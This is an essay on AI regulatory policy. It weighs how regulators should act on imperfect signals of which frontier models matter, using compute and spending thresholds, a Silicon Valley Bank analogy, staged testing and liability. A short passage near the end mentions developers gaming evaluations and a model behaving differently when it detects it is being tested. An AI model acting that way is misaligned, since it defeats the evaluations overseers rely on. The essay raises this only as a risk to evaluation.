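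Past models surprised people for a different reason almost every time, so a regulator who had learned from one case would probably have looked in the wrong place for the next. After GPT-3, the obvious lesson was to watch scale, but the next surprise came from ChatGPT's chat interface.

We can't estimate an error rate from these seven cases. People remember them, like the stories about rejected papers, because they already know the outcome. Even if the five important cases were a random sample, catching two of them would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. A fair test would need a list of every large model from some period, made before anyone knew which were important, with each signal recorded at the time.

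## How should a regulator act on a signal that is often wrong?

On past models, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably have caught two of the five important cases, and it would also have flagged GPT-4.5, which was not one of them. A signal that poor can still be worth acting on if the damage the regulator's response prevents when the signal is right outweighs the burden it imposes when the signal is wrong.

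### When a doubtful warning is enough

Suppose p is the probability that a flagged model matters, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. A regulator who acts on the flag expects to lose (1 − p) × F, and one who ignores it expects to lose p × M. Acting is therefore the better choice when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) set out the rule for this decision in *Decision curve analysis revisited*. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He therefore considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy.

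If missing an important AI model does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, acting on a flag is worthwhile when the flagged model has more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of being important. A signal with 24% precision is well above that threshold. Acting on 100 flags would produce 76 false alarms, for 76 units of harm, while ignoring them would miss 24 important models, for 480 units. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold rises to 50%. Acting on the flags would still do 76 units of harm, while ignoring them would do only 24. The last column of the table shows the same signal when only 1 model in 100 is important, which cuts its precision to about 7%.

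| A miss costs, compared with a false alarm | Bar for acting | Act at 24% precision? | Act at 7% precision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| 20 times as much | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| 10 times as much | 9% | Yes | No |
| 3 times as much | 25% | Just short | No |
| The same | 50% | No | No |

F depends on how the regulator responds. Asking a company for its test results may take a few days of staff time, whereas delaying a release by three months could cost the company a large part of a year's revenue. The same warning can justify asking for the results but not delaying the release.

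M is the loss that the response would prevent, so a late warning is worth less. Suppose a response would almost always work with nine months' notice but only one time in ten with a week's notice. If M was 20 times the harm of a false alarm with nine months' notice, it is only twice that harm with a week's notice. The precision needed to justify the response then rises from 5% to 33%, so a signal with 24% precision is no longer enough.

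### Arguments about probability, arguments about cost

Two officials can agree that a model has a 10% chance of mattering and still disagree about what to do. If one thinks a miss would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the other thinks five times as much, the first should act when the probability is above about 5% and the second when it is above about 17%. More evidence about the model will settle their disagreement only if it moves the probability below 5% or above 17%.

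Data alone can't settle how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. Rousson and Zumbrunn call this ratio typically subjective, and expect it to vary between doctors and between patients. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists three value judgements needed to set an acceptable level of risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. But regulators can work out what ratio their own habits imply. An official who won't act until 90% sure is treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss. That might be right for banning a product, but it is hard to defend for sending a questionnaire.

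The "evidence dilemma" is a dispute of this kind in which the two errors are acting too early and waiting too long. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma but recommends no policy. People who do recommend one mostly emphasise one of the two errors.

#### The case for waiting

People who favour waiting worry most about rules that outlast the technology they were written for. In *A Moving Target* (July 2025), Leicht wrote that EU lawmakers had repeatedly written rules for the AI of the day. They added compute thresholds for general-purpose models, then had to adjust again when developers turned to reasoning models.

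Leicht also doubts that anyone can identify the next approach in time. Advanced chips suit almost any kind of AI, so the people who track them could not have foreseen reasoning models. Effects on jobs and growth are easier to interpret, but they may appear too late. Leicht concludes that nobody yet knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 because, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*, he agreed with its goals but opposed a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

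Small developers are the other concern. Brundage and colleagues accept that a start-up might give up on launching a product if it can't manage even a basic audit.

Under the decision rule, a regulator needs stronger evidence to act if a mistaken regulation is likely to persist. Suppose a false alarm that lasts a year does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 20. If lawmakers leave the useless regulation in place for ten years, the false alarm does 10 units of harm, and the probability needed to justify acting rises from 5% to 33%. An expiry date or a compulsory review would lower it again, so the objection that bad regulations persist is weaker if lawmakers can reliably undo their mistakes.

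However, people have long argued for waiting. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying it was "much too early to think about regulation". Advice to wait is of little use without some idea of what would end the wait.

#### The case for acting early

Supporters of early action think a high standard of proof helps whoever benefits from delay. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to put off regulation. The comparison is imperfect. The US Surgeon General had reported by 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were resisting good evidence, whereas a regulator looking at a new AI model may have hardly any.

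Casper and colleagues' main proposal doesn't depend on that comparison. They want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as registration, and set out 15 goals for such rules.

A regulator who waits can also end up acting too late. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used automated trading tool. A regulator who steps in on limited information might prevent a crash, but one who waits for full information may find that no response works any more. On this view, the case for a strong response can weaken as knowledge improves.

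*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes a position between the two. It accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting when the harm would be severe. It argues that less urgent risks can wait for better evidence, partly because AI capability does not usually jump when compute and other inputs grow steadily. That assumption is reasonable for most models but least reliable for a paradigm-shifting one.

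The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Leicht opposed a proposed federal ban on state AI laws and supports reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and outside testing. Both sides accept duties that cost little and produce information. They disagree about expensive duties that are hard to reverse, where misjudging either cost matters most.

### Rules for large companies

Regulators could avoid many judgements about individual models by writing rules for companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. A covered company might have to report regularly on whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training,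 storing or using. It would also report major decisions between these regular reports. The rules would not have to define a "new model", which is difficult because developers constantly adjust and combine old ones.

A spending rule would reduce misses at the leading companies. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, beat many larger models at mathematics and programming, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047. A spending rule would still have covered OpenAI, as well as Anthropic, which trained Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP in 2026. Rules for companies can also deal with dangers that don't come from any one model, such as poor protection of research secrets or sabotage by an employee.

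Spending has another advantage over dangerous abilities as a trigger for strict duties. If the duties began only when a company discovered a dangerous ability, the company would have a reason not to look for one. A spending trigger doesn't create that incentive, because a company's annual spending doesn't depend on what it finds.

False alarms would fall on large companies that are doing nothing new. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so the total burden would be limited. Firms might try to avoid scrutiny by splitting their spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law can already treat related companies as one.

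With this threshold, a regulator would instead miss models from small developers. OpenAI was probably spending far less than $1 billion a year when it built GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so the threshold would have missed both. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might one day spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for regulating those. They argue that rules for the biggest developers would still be necessary. That seems right, but those rules wouldn't help a regulator spot a new method if a small laboratory found it first.

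### Silicon Valley Bank and the size line

Ball and Ramakrishnan cite financial regulation as a model. American banking rules have long depended on size. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, apply the standards to banks above $100 billion.

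Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. It grew from $71 billion to $211 billion in assets between 2019 and 2021, according to Barr (2023), who was then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. The Federal Reserve placed the bank in the least strict of four categories for large banks.

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it had sold securities at a loss and needed to raise money. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, when Californian officials closed the bank. On 12 March the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer announced that they would guarantee even SVB's uninsured deposits, using a legal exception for systemic risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2023). Shareholders got no protection,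 according to the joint statement in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* (2023). The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific's summary of the Federal Reserve inspector general's review.

Silicon Valley Bank turned out to threaten the whole financial system, although it was below the threshold for the strictest rules. Barr told the Senate that it was neither extremely large nor highly connected to other financial firms. Size was a poor measure of the danger, which the Congressional Research Service (2023) attributes to contagion, meaning that a run on one bank might frighten depositors at others.

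A lower size threshold might not have saved SVB. The Federal Reserve calculated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about $14 billion short of the cash-like assets it needed in February 2023, which is only about a third of the deposits it lost on 9 March. Barr accepts that stricter rules might not have prevented the failure, though they would have left SVB better prepared. According to *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), a client note by the law firm Davis Polk, the inspector general blamed the looser size rules only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

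But the older rules also applied the full requirement for cash-like assets to any bank with at least $10 billion of foreign exposure, even if it was below $250 billion, and SVB passed the foreign-exposure threshold in 2020. An AI law could similarly cover a developer that crosses any one of several thresholds, such as training compute, spending or number of users. This would reduce misses but cause more false alarms. A company could still stay just below every threshold, and the Federal Reserve notes that SVB might have done so.

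Supervisors had also noticed much of what was wrong. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. According to the Federal Reserve, its own staff kept collecting evidence and seeking consensus. They spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, and SVB failed before they delivered it. They had rated the bank satisfactory in July 2021, and that autumn they doubted whether it was reasonable to change the rating so soon. In the terms of the decision rule, they demanded very strong evidence for a response that would have done fairly little harm if it proved unnecessary. An AI regulator with excellent signals could also fail by demanding too much evidence before acting.

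### Comparing each model with the best one

A law can define a frontier model by comparison with other models instead of by a fixed number. Brundage and colleagues' definition covers systems no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

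A threshold set relative to the best model moves without new legislation, so it prevents the false alarms that accumulate above a fixed threshold. But the number of models it covers depends on the speed of progress. Suppose the best model scores 160 on a capability index and the record has been rising by 14 points a year. A threshold set at the record from a year ago would be 146. If progress slowed to 6 points a year, the threshold would rise to 154, and a model scoring 150 would no longer qualify, although it is no less capable than before.

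Models also stop meeting a relative definition when their rivals improve. A model that could help a novice make a weapon last year can still do so this year, even if it is now two years behind the best models. The FDA can withdraw its breakthrough label when a better drug appears, which makes sense because the label is meant to speed up promising medicines. A rule meant to contain a danger also needs a fixed threshold for that danger.

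The signal can also miss specialised models. A model trained on biological data might be dangerous in its own field but score badly on general benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks. They also suggest letting technically expert officials grant quick exemptions to reduce false alarms. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, want policymakers to be able to replace the measure as well as change the threshold.

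### Light duties first, strict ones after testing

Regulators can also place light requirements on many developers and stricter ones on the few whose models give cause for concern. SB 53 partly does this, but its stricter duties depend on a company's revenue rather than on what its model can do. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, according to the California Assembly analysis.

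A second stage of testing can greatly improve precision. Suppose a low threshold flags 40 of 100 large models, including all 4 important ones. If tests then catch 3 of the 4 and wrongly flag a tenth of the other 36, strict duties apply to about seven models, three of them important. Precision rises from 10% to about 45%, enough to justify a response whenever a miss does at least 1.2 times as much harm as a false alarm. The drawback is that the tests miss one important model, so the strict duties don't apply to it.

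How much a passed test proves depends on how common the harmful behaviour is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a risky model with one that produces harmful answers half as often, and asks what it means if neither testers nor scoring software find any harm in 520 prompts. Suppose a regulator initially sees a 20% chance that the model is the risky one:

- If the risky model gives a harmful answer once in 100 prompts, a clean result cuts the chance to about 2%.
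- If it does so once in 1,000 prompts, the clean result only cuts the chance to about 16%.

With a 5% threshold, the regulator could relax in the first case but not in the second. Standard tests can therefore rule out common faults in a model but provide little evidence about rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur shows that better methods help more than longer tests. If an attack works on nine in ten dangerous models and one in ten safe ones, a single failed attempt is as reassuring as roughly 4,400 clean prompts at the one-in-1,000 rate.

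Developers may also game the tests. Leicht expects any test that triggers legal duties to be either so vague that companies can't tell whether they are covered, or so specific that they can train a model to score low on it. Requiring outside testing at the first stage, before anyone knows the result, would remove developers' incentive to avoid testing, but it would not stop a model from behaving differently when it detects a test.

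*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, suggests basing the strictness of the rules partly on a firm's history and how innovative its model is. It says that nobody yet knows how to filter out harmless models while catching dangerous ones. But asking how innovative a model is could help a regulator notice a new training method before the model has done anything remarkable, if developers have to describe their methods.

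### Paying for harm afterwards

Courts can hold developers responsible after harm occurs, which doesn't require anyone to recognise an important model in advance. American judges already use a test similar to the decision rule. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and let California's attorney general sue.

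Liability spares harmless models the cost of advance approval, although fear of lawsuits may keep some useful products off the market. It can compensate the first victims of a model that everyone missed, but it can't prevent the harm to them. It also deters a company only up to the amount the company can afford to lose. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a disaster costing $10 billion. Society should want the precaution if the chance of disaster is above about 0.1%. A developer worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution is worth the money to the developer only if the chance is above about 1%. If the chance is 0.5%, the developer saves money on average by taking the risk.

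Leicht adds that liability law works better for ordinary products than for AI agents that act on their own, because it is harder to say who is responsible for what an agent did. Compulsory insurance would help when a developer is small, since an insurer could pay damages that the developer could not. But the insurer would have to set a price before any harm had occurred, so it would need to judge which models were dangerous.
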